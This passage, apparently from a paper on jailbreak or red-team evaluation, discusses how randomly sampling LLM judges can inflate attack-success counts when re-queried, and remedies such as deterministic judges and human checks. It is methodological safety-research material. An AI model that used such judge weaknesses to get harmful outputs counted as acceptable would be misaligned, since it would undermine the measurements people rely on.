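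Judges that sample their own answers also introduce error. Feng and colleagues point out that asking such a judge again can have the same effect as asking the target again, so a borderline response may eventually pass. Luo and Han avoid most of this by removing the randomness from their judge. An evaluator can also have people check the responses that the judge counted as successes. If the first counted success on a request is false, they would need to check the later ones before recording a failure.
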